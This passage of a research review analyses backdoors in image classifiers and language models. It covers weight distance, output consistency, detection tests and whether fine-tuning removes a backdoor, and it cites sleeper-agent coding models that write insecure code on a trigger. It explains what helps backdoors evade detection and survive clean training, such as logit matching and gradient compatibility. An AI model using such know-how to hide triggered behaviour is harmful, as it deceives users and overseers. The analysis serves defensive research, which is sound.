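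The nearby runs also had less opportunity to move, because their learning rate was 0.001, while the run from random weights began at 0.1. This favours the by-product view, but the small effect of longer training is evidence against it. Tuning on the full training set lasted up to 20,000 steps, ten times as long as tuning on 640 images, but the distance was only 1.4 times as large. A steady drift would have multiplied it by ten and a random walk by about three. Something besides a shortage of steps may therefore have kept the weights close, as the loss-landscape account predicts. The evidence is weak, because the two runs used different amounts of data and Zhang and colleagues report each run at its best checkpoint rather than its last.

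### Detection and removal

Zhang and colleagues ran detection and removal tests on three backdoored networks. One started from random weights. The other two started from the clean network, and one of these also learned to match the clean network's logits on clean images.

Backdoored networks tend to be unusually confident about images with random noise, and one detection test relies on this. It easily exposed the distant backdoor but neither of the nearby ones. Another test looks for a single small pixel pattern that pushes many images into the planted class, and the testers knew which class that was. The distant backdoor was again the easiest to detect, and the logit-matched one was the hardest.

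Removal followed the same order. Fine-tuning on 2,000 samples completely removed the distant backdoor, partly removed the ordinary nearby one, and failed to remove the logit-matched one. A stronger method, which uses a separate clean network to guide the fine-tuning, also removed the distant backdoor completely but left attack success at about 20% in the nearby networks.

These results fit the view that closeness to the original network protects a backdoor, but the distant network also differed from the others in its starting weights and learning rate. Distance also doesn't explain why the logit-matched backdoor was harder to remove than the ordinary nearby one, because the two networks were about equally far from the original. With 640 images, the distance was 1.33 with logit matching and 1.51 without it. With the full training set, it was 2.23 with logit matching and 2.11 without it.

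### Similar distances, different outputs

Zhang and colleagues also measured how closely each network's outputs on clean images matched the original's. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much two sets of probabilities differ and is zero when they are identical. The correlation in the table measures how closely the two networks agree on which images they classify correctly.

| Starting weights and data | Restraint during training | Distance | Attack success | KL divergence | Correlation |
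|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, 640 images | None | 1.510 | 97.63% | 0.071 | 0.697 |
| Clean, 640 images | Penalty on distance | 0.879 | 93.48% | 0.063 | 0.729 |
| Clean, 640 images | Logit matching | 1.331 | 97.28% | 0.014 | 0.859 |
| Clean, full data | None | 2.109 | 99.35% | 0.051 | 0.739 |
| Clean, full data | Logit matching | 2.233 | 99.32% | 0.023 | 0.822 |
| Random, full data | Penalty on distance | 1.448 | 97.89% | 0.050 | 0.718 |
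| Random, full data | Penalty weighted by sensitivity | 9.075 | 99.44% | 0.055 | 0.765 |
| Random, full data | None | 44.10 | 99.57% | 0.193 | 0.547 |
| Random, full data | Logit matching | 49.47 | 99.44% | 0.111 | 0.674 |

With 640 images, penalising distance shortened the shift by 42% but lowered the divergence by only 11%. Logit matching shortened the shift by 12% and lowered the divergence by 80%. With the full training set, logit matching made the shift slightly longer and still more than halved the divergence.

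The runs from random weights show the same pattern. A penalty on distance from the clean weights brought one network to within 1.45 of them, so training can reach a nearby backdoor without starting from the clean network. Another penalty restrained each weight according to the estimated sensitivity of the clean loss to that weight. The network trained with it ended six times as far away, but its divergence was almost the same. The loss-landscape account would predict this if the extra distance lay in flat directions.

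Limiting the change in each weight made the outputs less consistent. With 640 images, a limit of 0.001 per weight raised the divergence from 0.071 to 0.098 and lowered clean accuracy from 93.58% to 92.95%. This fits the possible effect of tight limits under the loss-landscape account, but Zhang and colleagues did not measure whether the change lay in steeper directions.

Starting from a clean model does not guarantee that a backdoor stays hidden. When Zhang and colleagues tuned a BERT model on 64 film reviews, its clean accuracy fell from 93.59% to 78.91%. With logit matching, it fell only to 84.85%, but a user would still notice the drop.

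### Why matching logits preserves the outputs

Suppose that the altered network changes the logit of class $i$ by $\epsilon_i$ on a clean input. If $p$ is the original list of probabilities and $p^*$ the new one, then

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p^*) = \log\sum_i p_i e^{\epsilon_i} - \sum_i p_i\epsilon_i \approx \tfrac12\sum_i p_i(\epsilon_i-\bar\epsilon)^2, \qquad \bar\epsilon=\sum_i p_i\epsilon_i .$$

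The approximation holds for small changes and equals half the variance of the logit changes, with each class weighted by its original probability. For a linear classifier, its average over the clean data equals the rise in clean loss given in the loss-landscape account. Both formulas measure how unevenly the logits have moved.

Zhang and colleagues prove two upper bounds that use the squared logit changes. For small changes in a linear classifier, the rise in clean loss is at most about the average of $\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\epsilon_i^2$. For any classifier that turns logits into probabilities in the usual way,

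$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p^*) \le \big(\tfrac12+o(1)\big)\sum_i \epsilon_i^2 ,$$

where $o(1)$ is an error that vanishes as the logit changes shrink. Logit matching makes the sum on the right small, which forces the divergence to be small too.

This bound can be improved, although Zhang and colleagues call it tight in the first version of their paper. Hoeffding's lemma shows that the divergence is at most one eighth of the squared gap between the largest and smallest logit changes. This new bound is never more than $\tfrac14\sum_i\epsilon_i^2$, and it holds for changes of any size. If two classes start at 50% each and their logits move by 0.5 in opposite directions, the new bound is 0.125 and the true divergence is 0.120.

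The bounds explain why logit matching helps, but they are far above the divergence measured in these experiments. The logit distances Zhang and colleagues report appear to be averages over the classes rather than sums, since some measured divergences would otherwise exceed the bound. If so, the logit-matched network with 640 images has a total squared change of 3.56, and the improved bound allows a divergence of 0.89, over sixty times the measured 0.014. Much of the gap is probably because the network is confident on most images, and logit changes alter confident predictions very little.

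The KL bound does not include the weights or their distance from the original, so it applies equally to a distant network. The last two rows of the table are consistent with this, since among the networks more than 40 away, the logit-matched one had the lower divergence. The bound is also an imperfect guide to consistency, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged but increases the sum of squares. On the film reviews, logit matching gave the smallest logit distance of the methods tested but not the smallest divergence.

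### How far ordinary training moves the weights

If the small size of the change is a by-product, harmless fine-tuning should also leave a model near its original weights. *How fine can fine-tuning be?* (2020) found this in a language model with about 100 million weights. After 100 to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning, the weights were much closer to the pretrained ones than two random initialisations are to each other. The distance grew with the number of steps.

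The weights of recent language models change even less in relative terms. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) measured the relative gap between old and new weights in Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B after different types of training. The gap was about 0.14% in both models after reinforcement learning. After supervised fine-tuning, it was 0.35% in the larger model and 0.94% in the smaller. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a relative change of about 0.11% in the main layers of a 14-billion-parameter model after 200 steps of reinforcement learning. No weight changed by more than 1% of the standard deviation of the weights in its matrix.

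Zhang and colleagues do not report the norm of the clean ResNet-34, but it can be roughly estimated from the distance of 44.10. If the two networks' weights differ as much as two independent random draws do, dividing the distance by 1.41 gives a norm of about 31. Their nearby backdoors would then have changed the weights by 5% to 7%, well above the figures for harmless tuning of language models. A shift of this size is therefore not small by every standard of ordinary training, but this does not show that backdoors need larger changes, because the architectures, training methods and measures of change all differ.

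Training that implants no backdoor can also move weights further when the task or the architecture changes. *TLDChoiceNet* (2026) found that weights moved further during transfer learning when the new dataset differed more from the original. *LENS* (2026) replaced some operations in a small vision transformer and retrained it on CIFAR-10, which changed two weight matrices in the first block by 30% and 49%. This was a much larger intervention than ordinary fine-tuning.

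Harmless tuning also changes a model's outputs. *Conditional Language Learning with Context* (2024) measured an average KL divergence of 0.082 between LLaMA-2 7B and a copy fine-tuned in the standard way. Presenting the same training text differently reduced it to 0.036. These figures compare next-token predictions, so they are not directly comparable with those for CIFAR-10. But given these figures, a user who finds a small divergence after tuning has little reason to suspect a backdoor.

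The most informative control would be to tune the same clean ResNet-34 on the same images for the same number of steps, without the backdoor. If its weights also moved by about 1.5, the closeness would not be evidence of anything specific to backdoors. Zhang and colleagues' published comparisons do not include this control.

### Random changes of the same size

The noise experiment in the margin account suggested that the direction of a weight change can matter far more than its length. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring the Vulnerability of Deep Neural Networks*, compared random weight changes with changes chosen to raise the loss as fast as possible. If the gradient has length $G$ and the network has $k$ weights, then for a small change of length $s$

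$$\text{largest rise in loss} \approx sG, \qquad \text{average rise for a random change} \approx \frac{s^2\,\mathrm{tr}(H)}{2k},$$

where $\mathrm{tr}(H)$ is the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues. The average effect of a random change therefore depends on the average curvature, which is low because most directions are nearly flat.

Sun and colleagues also used a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10, so their results are comparable with those for the backdoored networks. The lengths of 4.6 and 46 below assume about 21 million weights, each changed by 0.001 or 0.01, respectively.

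| Change to the weights | Length | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful direction | 0.2 | 71.4% |
| Harmful direction | 0.5 | 13.8% |
| Backdoor tuned on 640 images | 1.51 | 93.6% |
| Random direction | 4.6 | about 94.3% |
| Harmful direction | 4.6 | 36.1% |
| Backdoored network trained from random weights | 44.1 | 94.7% |
| Random direction | 46 | 75.1% |
| Harmful direction | 46 | 10.0% |

A change of length 0.5 in a harmful direction made the classifier nearly useless, while a random change nine times as long barely affected its accuracy. The backdoor, of length 1.51, lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. At a length of around 45, accuracy ranged from chance level to that of a normal network. High clean accuracy after a small change is therefore unremarkable. The attacker's change stands out because it strongly affects triggered inputs, which a random change of the same length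 is very unlikely to do.

However, random changes can do harm. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026) replaced the weight change from a language model's post-training with random changes of the same size in each matrix. With the same prompts, the original model got 63% of its completed answers to school mathematics problems right, compared with 42% after the real change and 7% to 8% after the random ones. A large trained update can therefore do much less damage than noise of the same size, presumably because it avoids the steep directions that noise partly enters.

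The size at which noise becomes harmful also depends on the model's training. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) proves that, in a two-layer linear network, noise of a fixed size raises the loss more as pretraining continues. Most of the damage in that network grows with the squared norms of the weight matrices. A weight change that has little effect on one network can therefore badly damage another, even if its absolute size is the same.

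A short distance guarantees consistency in one sense. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that language models perform almost identically under a certain amount of Gaussian weight noise, and derives a limit on how much fine-tuning can lower their noise-averaged performance. If a score between 0 and 1 is averaged over noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ per weight, shifting the weights by a distance $s$ changes the average by at most about $0.4\,s/\sigma$. When $\sigma$ is 0.01, changing the average by 0.1 requires a shift of at least 0.0025. The closest backdoor in Zhang and colleagues' table was about 350 times further away than that, so this guarantee cannot explain why it was hard to notice.

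### Separating distance, direction and consistency

Swapping two hidden neurons in a layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves a neural network's output unchanged on every input. Shuffling many neurons in a backdoored network whose weights are close to the original's can therefore move it far from the original without changing its behaviour. Fine-tuning the shuffled copy on the same batches would also change each neuron in the same way as before the shuffle. So a small Euclidean distance from the original cannot by itself make a backdoor harder to detect from outputs or harder to remove by fine-tuning. It can only affect tests that compare the network's weights with the original's.

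A small weight change could still indicate something useful, such as that the backdoored network has kept the original's features. To test this, researchers would have to match up corresponding neurons before measuring distance. They would also have to separate the effects of distance, direction and output consistency. For a small change $\delta$, the average KL divergence on clean inputs is about $\tfrac12\delta^\top F\delta$, where $F$ is the matrix of the divergence's second derivatives. The length and direction of $\delta$ therefore determine the divergence. Researchers can still vary the direction while holding length and divergence fixed, because many changes of the same length give the same divergence.

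An experiment could implant the same backdoor in many copies of one clean network, with equal attack success and equal margins for the planted label. One group of copies would have the same distance from the clean weights but different divergences, and a second would have the same divergence but different distances. A third group would match on both but differ in how sharply the loss on the user's later training data curves along the weight change. Half of each group would be trained from the clean weights and half from random weights with a penalty for distance from the clean ones, all with the same learning rate and number of steps.

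The controls would be clean tuning and random noise. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) scales Gaussian noise to a set fraction of each layer's norm, and the same method could match the noise to the size of the attacker's shift in each layer. *What a Weight Update Buys* (2026) offers a suitable measure of direction, the ratio of how far a trained change moves a language model's outputs to how far a random change of the same size moves them. In its standard runs of supervised and preference training, this ratio fell as the weights moved further, so the comparison has to be made at equal distances from the starting weights.

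If backdoors became harder to detect as divergence fell, even at a fixed distance, output consistency would explain why backdoors close to the clean network go unnoticed. If distance still predicted detection at a fixed divergence, it would reflect something that the clean outputs do not capture. The gradient account predicts that curvature on the user's data will affect removal more than distance or divergence does. If the copies that started from random weights lost their backdoors sooner than matched copies that started from the clean network, the starting point itself would matter.

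## When does fine-tuning remove the backdoor?

Published experiments report almost every outcome, from backdoors that disappear after a little clean fine-tuning to others that still work every time. The gradient account attributes these differences to the learning rate, the curvature of the clean loss and the way the clean and backdoor gradients line up. A survival rate alone is a poor test of it, because a backdoor can survive for three different reasons. If fine-tuning changes the weights by $\Delta\theta$ in total, then for small changes

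$$\Delta\mathcal{L}_{\text{bd}} \approx G_{\text{bd}}^{\top}\Delta\theta = \|G_{\text{bd}}\|\,\|\Delta\theta\|\cos\psi ,$$

where $\psi$ is the angle between the backdoor gradient and the change. The backdoor loss stays the same if the weights hardly move, perhaps because the user froze them. It also stays the same if they move a long way at right angles to the backdoor gradient. If $\cos\psi$ is negative, the clean task reinforces the backdoor.

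These cases often have the same attack success rate. If the planted output has a margin of 10, fine-tuning can reduce it to 1 and the attack still succeeds every time.

### Coding agents

Zhan and colleagues provide the most detailed recent evidence on language models. They fine-tuned all the weights of three backdoored coding models for 3,000 steps, training the models to imitate 5,000 clean, successful attempts at programming tasks. This supervised fine-tuning cut the attack success rate from 100% to between 7% and 20%. A further 150 steps of reinforcement learning, which rewarded the models for fixing software faults, barely changed that rate.

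The table adds two variations. One places the trigger at the first possible position in the task instead of a random one. The other comes from an earlier version of the experiment, in which the same programming tasks could appear in the attacker's data, the user's data and the test. Each figure is a percentage of 100 triggered test cases.

| Model | Data | Random position, before and after reinforcement learning | First position, before and after |
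|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | Separate tasks | 8, 7 | 0, 0 |
| 7 billion | Separate tasks | 20, 20 | 2, 2 |
| 30 billion | Separate tasks | 7, 8 | 6, 12 |
| 3 billion | Overlapping tasks | 49, 55 | not reported |
| 7 billion | Overlapping tasks | 40, 44 | 51, 70 |

The earlier version used the same optimizer settings, yet the smallest model kept 49% of its attacks instead of 8%. Only two of the complete examples used to insert the backdoor also appeared in the user's data, so direct repetition probably didn't cause the difference. The shared tasks may have contributed, or results may vary widely from run to run. Either way, the 7% to 20% range is not a reliable forecast for other models.

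Most rates probably stayed the same during reinforcement learning because it barely moved the weights, as noted in the gradient account. That can't explain the rise from 51% to 70%. With 100 independent test cases on each occasion, that rise would be nearly three standard errors, whereas the rise from 6% to 12% could easily be chance. Reinforcement may have caused the larger rise, or the model may have become better at carrying out commands in general, including the planted one. Zhan and colleagues leave the mechanism open.

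In *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write insecure code when a trigger appeared, and the behaviour persisted through reinforcement learning meant to make the models helpful, honest and harmless. In one configuration the behaviour became slightly more frequent, which Hubinger and colleagues thought might be noise or improved ability. In *Malice in Agentland* (2025), Boisvert and colleagues found that reinforcement learning improved performance on clean tasks and left attack success essentially unchanged. Backdoors also survived reinforcement learning in the newer coding experiments, but those experiments show that this is weak evidence that a backdoor will survive supervised fine-tuning.

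The 30-billion-parameter model is a poor example of a hidden backdoor because its performance dropped sharply when the researchers inserted the backdoor, from 33.7% of 300 software tasks solved to 6.7%. Clean fine-tuning removed most of the backdoor but did not restore the lost ability, and the model then solved 5.3% of the tasks.

### Strength and compatibility

To test what predicts whether a backdoor survives fine-tuning, Zhan and colleagues made variants of one backdoored model that differed mainly in strength or mainly in gradient compatibility. Strength mattered greatly when compatibility was near zero, consistent with the gradient account. They then compared variants within two groups of nearly equal strength, one around 12.9 and the other around 14.6. In both groups, attack success after fine-tuning generally rose with compatibility, though not at every step. Each variant was fine-tuned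 at least twice, so this is better evidence than a comparison of two single models.

This is also the only one of these experiments that measured compatibility in the weights themselves and deliberately varied it. It can therefore distinguish a neutral clean gradient from a helpful or harmful one, at least at the start of training. The distinction is approximate because every adjustment affected both properties to some extent.

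The two properties predict backdoor removal less well across models. In a further test, all three models had stronger backdoors, and compatibility was slightly positive in each. According to the first-order rule, clean training should have strengthened these backdoors at first.

| Model | Strength | Compatibility | Attack success after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 11.5 | +0.001 | 21% |
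| 7 billion | 14.3 | +0.016 | 74% |
| 30 billion | 16.1 | +0.024 | 37% |

All three rates are well above those of the ordinary backdoors, but fine-tuning still weakened the attacks. The largest model scored highest on both properties but kept only half as many attacks as the middle-sized one. The researchers measured compatibility on separate clean data, and compatibility can change after the first few steps, so the initial values may no longer have applied.

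### Learning rate and depth

Older work on BERT shows the effect of the learning rate more clearly. In *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning*, Li, Song and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned backdoored models for three passes through SST-2, a collection of short film reviews. At a learning rate of 0.00002, every backdoor worked. At 0.00007, the ordinary ones flipped the model's label for fewer than half of the reviews. At 0.0001, two ordinary backdoors flipped 12% and 18% of labels, compared with an error rate of 8.9% for a BERT model with no backdoor.

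This trend agrees with the gradient account and with Kurita and colleagues' results. It doesn't test the more specific prediction that only the product of learning rate and steps matters, because the number of passes stayed the same.

Li and colleagues also found that depth mattered. A backdoor that already responded to the trigger in BERT's early layers still flipped 56.5% of reviews after fine-tuning at the highest learning rate. They concluded that fine-tuning mainly changes the top layers. To check this, they read a prediction from each of the twelve layers after fine-tuning, and the planted label had faded only in the top few. This is indirect evidence about the weights, since a layer's output also reflects changes in all the layers before it. If they are right, the early backdoor survived because the relevant weights hardly changed, and depth would matter only because this kind of training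 mainly changes the top layers.

### Familiar and unfamiliar data

In the 2021 experiments, backdoors tended to survive fine-tuning better when the attacker had prepared them on the user's own dataset. For one ordinary backdoor in a spam filter, attack success after fine-tuning was 82% when the attacker had used the user's collection of emails and 44% when the attacker had used a different one. When the two collections were swapped, the rates were 34% and 2%.

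This is probably because a model that already fits the user's data barely changes, as explained in the gradient account. In the runs described there, new data removed far more of the backdoor from the 7-billion-parameter coding model than familiar data did, but the runs differed in length. However, an earlier run on the familiar data, which lasted 3,100 steps like the run on new data, lowered attack success only from 20% to 17%. So the number of steps cannot explain the difference, though the kind of data still might.

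Cui and colleagues also ran their film-review test on two larger language models, with 1 and 1.5 billion parameters. The ordinary backdoor, which had kept 70% of its attack success in the half-billion-parameter model, lost almost all of it in these two. The backdoor with closely aligned gradients again kept its full effect. A third backdoor, made by editing the weights directly, worked only about half the time before fine-tuning, but fine-tuning did not weaken it in the larger models.

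The last result could be consistent with the finding that stronger backdoors survive better, though the two seem to conflict. An average rate of 50% could mean that the planted output has a wide margin on half the triggered inputs and never appears on the rest. Later training would then leave the rate at 50%. Measuring the margin on each triggered input would show whether this is the case.

### Updates too small to overcome the backdoor

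Many users fine-tune large language models with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the pretrained weights and trains a low-rank update to add to each weight matrix. In *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, Luong and Chen (2026) argue that backdoors survive this mainly because the update is too weak and points in unhelpful directions, and that its low rank matters less.

They analyse a linear classifier with weights $W$ and an update $\Delta W$, multiplied by a scaling factor $s$. The original weights favour the planted label on a triggered input, and the update has to outweigh them. Luong and Chen state that the correct label wins once $s$ exceeds

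$$s^{\star} = \frac{\rho_{\text{bd}}}{\rho_{\text{cl}}-\rho_{\text{tr}}}\cdot\frac{\sigma_W}{\sigma_\Delta} .$$

$\sigma_W$ and $\sigma_\Delta$ are the largest singular values of the original weights and the update. The three $\rho$ terms, each between 0 and 1, measure how strongly the original weights favour the planted label, how strongly the update favours the correct label on the clean input, and how much the trigger can disturb the update's effect. If these terms are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, and $\sigma_W$ is 20 times $\sigma_\Delta$, the threshold is 50.

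The proposition assumes that the backdoor's strength is at least $\rho_{\text{bd}}$, but a guarantee of removal requires it to be at most $\rho_{\text{bd}}$. The result holds with this small correction.

In BERT and RoBERTa models, the largest singular value of the LoRA updates was far below that of the original weights in every layer measured. The models could also already do much of the task before fine-tuning. One backdoored BERT model scored 86% on the user's product reviews, so the update had little to add. These measurements support the "hardly moved" explanation. Multiplying a finished update by larger and larger factors, without more training, would test this further. If the backdoor disappeared while clean accuracy held, the update had the right direction but was too small to remove the backdoor.

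When Cui and colleagues froze part of a model before training it on mathematics and programming, the backdoor kept working every time, but the model solved only about 10% of the programming tasks, compared with 46% after full training. The backdoor's survival is weak evidence of reinforcement, because the model had barely learned programming.

### Image classifiers and sharpness-aware training

*Enhancing Fine-Tuning based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2023) compares ordinary fine-tuning with sharpness-aware training, which also seeks weights whose neighbours have low loss. The experiments used an 18-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 with 10% poisoned images. At each step, sharpness-aware training finds a small weight change that raises the loss on clean images, then updates the original weights using the gradient at the changed weights. The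 version used in the paper allows larger changes to larger weights in this search.

The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded for six of the ten triggers. The columns after "Before" show results for different amounts of clean data, as a share of the original training set.

| Trigger | Before | Ordinary, 1% | Ordinary, 5% | Ordinary, 10% | Sharpness-aware, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
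| Small patch | 93.8 | 6.1 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Slight warping of the image | 98.9 | 9.8 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Pattern that varies with the image | 98.4 | 69.5 | 65.9 | 10.4 | 1.1 |
| Faint picture over the whole image | 97.7 | 88.0 | 82.2 | 77.2 | 4.9 |
| Low-frequency pattern | 99.1 | 98.9 | 93.9 | 69.2 | 3.8 |
| Pattern built to excite chosen neurons | 100.0 | 99.7 | 35.5 | 99.6 | 4.1 |

With 5% clean data, ordinary fine-tuning lowered average attack success across all ten triggers from 95.7% to 38.8%, and the sharpness-aware method lowered it to 2.5%. Clean accuracy was about 92% after both. On Tiny ImageNet, a harder set with 200 classes, average attack success was 41.8% after ordinary fine-tuning and 1.2% after the sharpness-aware method, but the sharpness-aware method reduced clean accuracy by about four points.

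More clean data usually helped ordinary fine-tuning remove the backdoor. It probably also meant more training steps, because the default was 100 passes through the available data. The last row, which goes from 99.7% to 35.5% and back to 99.6%, suggests that single runs can be very unreliable.

Zhu and colleagues attribute the backdoor's survival in some cases to the size of the neurons' weights. In the last convolutional layer, the neurons that responded most to the trigger tended to have the largest weight norms. Ordinary fine-tuning hardly changed any of the norms in that layer, and the gradients from clean data were very small. Sharpness-aware training produced larger gradients and shrank the weights of the neurons most closely tied to the backdoor.

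This evidence is consistent with the weights hardly moving, but doesn't establish that. A neuron's weight vector can turn by 60 degrees, which moves it by its own length, without changing its norm. The norms also stayed nearly the same for every trigger, including the patch and the warping, whose backdoors ordinary fine-tuning removed. An unchanged norm therefore seems a poor sign that a backdoor has survived, though the norm measurements came from networks with 5% poisoned data and the removal rates from networks with 10%.

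### Changing only the last layer

*Efficient Backdoor Removal Through Natural Gradient Fine-tuning* offers a better way to distinguish frozen weights from weights that training barely moves. Its experiments tuned different parts of the same kind of network, using the same dataset and 1% clean data. The curvature in the table is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian of the clean loss.

| Training | Patch: curvature | Patch: attack success | Patch: clean accuracy | Faint picture: curvature | Faint picture: attack success | Faint picture: clean accuracy |
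|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 574 | 100% | 93.0% | 716 | 100% | 94.1% |
| All layers, ordinary | 4.4 | 4.9% | 85.9% | 4.7 | 4.8% | 87.6% |
| All but the last layer, ordinary | 4.7 | 5.0% | 85.6% | 5.1 | 4.9% | 87.2% |
| Last layer, ordinary | 556 | 98.3% | 90.2% | 542 | 97.3% | 93.5% |
| Last layer, natural gradient | 2.8 | 1.9% | 88.3% | 2.4 | 0.4% | 91.2% |

The methods in the last two rows change exactly the same weights, but the natural-gradient method removed the backdoors and ordinary training did not. The backdoors therefore survived ordinary training because it did not move the last layer far enough in the necessary directions, not because the earlier layers were frozen.

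The quadratic model explains why the methods could differ so much. Natural-gradient training multiplies the gradient by the inverse of $F$, the matrix that measures how sensitive the network's predictions are to weight changes. If $F$ equals the clean Hessian, one step with learning rate $\eta$ gives

$$\delta - \eta H^{-1}H\delta = (1-\eta)\,\delta .$$

Every part of the shift now shrinks at the same rate, however small the curvature in its direction. With $\eta = 0.1$, only 0.5% remains after 50 steps. Parts in directions with exactly zero curvature don't shrink, because the gradient there is zero and rescaling it does nothing.

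Results from longer ordinary training are also consistent with slow decay. When the last layer alone was trained for 2,500 passes instead of 100, attack success was 82% for the patch and 7% for the faint picture. At a constant learning rate, a shift that kept 99% of its length after 100 passes would keep 78% after 2,500, and one that kept 90% would keep 7%. Attack success isn't proportional to the length of the shift, but modest differences in curvature could produce a gap this large.

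Fine-tuning the last layer with Adam did little to remove the backdoor. Attack success stayed between 86% and 98% for six triggers, although the gradient account predicts that Adam weakens the protection from flatness. Adam may have had little effect because it rescales each weight separately, while a flat direction usually combines many weights. The natural gradient can rescale such combinations.

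### Do smoother minima contradict flat directions?

The natural-gradient work attributes successful removal to the network reaching a smoother minimum. The largest curvature was in the hundreds for its backdoored networks, compared with about 20 for a network trained without a backdoor, and it was much lower after successful removal. This is compatible with the claim that backdoors lie in flat directions, because the two claims concern different quantities.

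The loss-landscape account is about the clean loss in one direction, from the original weights to the backdoored ones. The clean loss can have a curvature of 0.001 in this direction, so that a shift of length 1 raises it by only 0.0005, even if its curvature in another direction is 574. The backdoor loss has to change steeply along the same shift, or the shift would not implant the backdoor. A minimum can therefore look flat or sharp depending on the loss and the direction.

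The experimenters trained the backdoored networks on poisoned data without starting from a clean network, so the comparison with the honest network isn't a before-and-after test either, and there was no small shift whose direction they could examine. Zhang and colleagues' test suggests that backdoors planted by a small shift may be harder to remove than the ones in these networks.

Lower curvature also may not be what removes the backdoor. The natural-gradient method changed only the last layer, yet the curvature of the whole network fell about 200-fold. Changing that layer can lower the measured curvature by making predictions more confident or by weakening the effect of earlier features on the logits. Sharpness-aware training of the last layer, which is designed to increase smoothness directly, still left attack success at 82% to 92%.

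Ordinary training on all layers may have removed the backdoor because its steps were large. At a curvature of 574, the quadratic model is stable only for learning rates below $2/\lambda_{\max}$, or about 0.0035, and the experiment used 0.01. Momentum, which carries part of each step into the next, raises the limit only to about 0.0066 at its usual setting of 0.9. The first steps could therefore have moved the network out of its minimum and into a smoother region, damaging the backdoor and some of the clean performance. Li, Bhagoji and colleagues' backdoors, which disappeared at a very high learning rate, may have been removed in the same way.

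This might also explain why the two sets of image experiments conflict. After ordinary training of the whole network on 1% clean data, 4.8% of attacks with the faint-picture trigger still succeeded in the first set and 88% in the second, although the stated learning rate and number of passes were the same. Clean accuracy fell by 6.5 points in the first set and by about one point in the second, which suggests that the weights moved much further in the first. Measuring the initial curvature in both would show whether instability is the reason. So far, the smoother-minimum results are compatible with the flat-directions explanation, and the contrast between optimizers in the last layer supports it more directly.

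Sharpness-aware training of the whole network is harder to explain with the quadratic model. If the clean gradient has length $g$ and the method evaluates the gradient at a distance $\rho$ from the current weights, the plain version speeds up decay along a direction of curvature $\lambda$ by a factor of $1+\rho\lambda/g$. With $\rho = 0.1$ and $g = 0.01$, that factor is 11 where the curvature is 1 and only 1.1 where it is 0.01. The method should therefore have the most effect in high-curvature directions. Its success suggests either that part of each backdoor lay in those directions or that the larger steps took the weights beyond the region where the quadratic model applies.

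### Larger models of images and text

Tests on CLIP models in 2025 and 2026 gave less encouraging results for ordinary fine-tuning. *Neural Antidote* (2025) found it acceptable against triggers that use only images but ineffective against those that use both images and text. In later tests by Liang and colleagues, two image-only backdoors kept attack success rates of 65% and 80% after fine-tuning, and two image-and-text backdoors kept 85% and 90%. Their own backdoor stayed above 96% under four fine-tuning defences.

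The choice of data also affects how well fine-tuning removes a backdoor. *Defending Multimodal Backdoored Models by Repulsive Visual Prompt Tuning* (2024) reports that fine-tuning on general image captions removed backdoors poorly when the user's real task was classification, because training on captions rewarded different features. In the coding models, however, less familiar data removed more of the backdoor. Similarity between datasets therefore has no fixed effect. The gradient account predicts this if removal depends on how the new training affects the weights that carry the backdoor.

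*Robust Defense Strategies for Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) reports a more successful case, in which fine-tuning cut attack success from 94.6% to 13.9% and changed clean accuracy by only 0.2 points. The method first detects the trigger and then chooses the fine-tuning data based on it, so it targets the backdoor in a way that an unsuspecting user's training would not.

The high survival rates in CLIP could come from any of the three causes. Liang and colleagues' theory supports reinforcement, but when an attack succeeds 96% of the time both before and after training, its margin may have grown, shrunk or stayed the same. Researchers could distinguish the causes by saving the model at regular intervals and recording the backdoor loss, the distance the weights have moved and the angle between that movement and the backdoor gradient. If the backdoor loss fell during clean training,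 that would be direct evidence of reinforcement.

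## Can the change be found in the weights?

Recording the backdoor loss during fine-tuning requires the trigger, which someone who has just downloaded a suspect model doesn't have. They can still run the model on many inputs and look for wrong outputs, or examine its weights.

### What testing can miss

Suppose that a random test input contains the trigger with probability $p$. The chance that $N$ independent tests all miss it is

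$$(1-p)^N \approx e^{-pN}.$$

If each test has a one-in-a-billion chance $p$ of including the trigger, a million tests will all miss it 99.9% of the time. Getting a 95% chance of including it at least once takes about $3/p$ tests, or three billion. The tester must also recognise the resulting output as wrong.

One in a billion is not an extreme assumption. The small language model SmolLM2 has a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A tester could find a trigger like Kurita and colleagues' "cf" by trying every token, if the trigger were a single token. But there are 2.4 billion possible pairs and about $6\times10^{18}$ sequences of four. One of Khilar's triggers, "Quartz ledger:", is four tokens long.

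Guided searches do better than random ones, but not reliably. Khilar cites a public competition in which searches guided by the model's gradients recovered about 16% of the triggers, little better than sampling sentences at random. Khilar also cites a more recent method that ran each suspect model under 510 settings and detected 36 of 41 backdoored models with no false alarms. Other tests look for side effects such as overconfidence on random noise, which exposed Zhang and colleagues' distant backdoor but not their nearby ones.

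### Pushing a suspect model towards each label

A different test, which requires access to the weights, is described in *CLIBE* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2024). They change a suspect model's weights slightly and observe how readily it then gives every input the same label. They reason that a backdoored model contains neurons that favour the planted label but are inactive on clean inputs. A small weight change might activate those neurons without the trigger, whereas a model without a backdoor has no such neurons.

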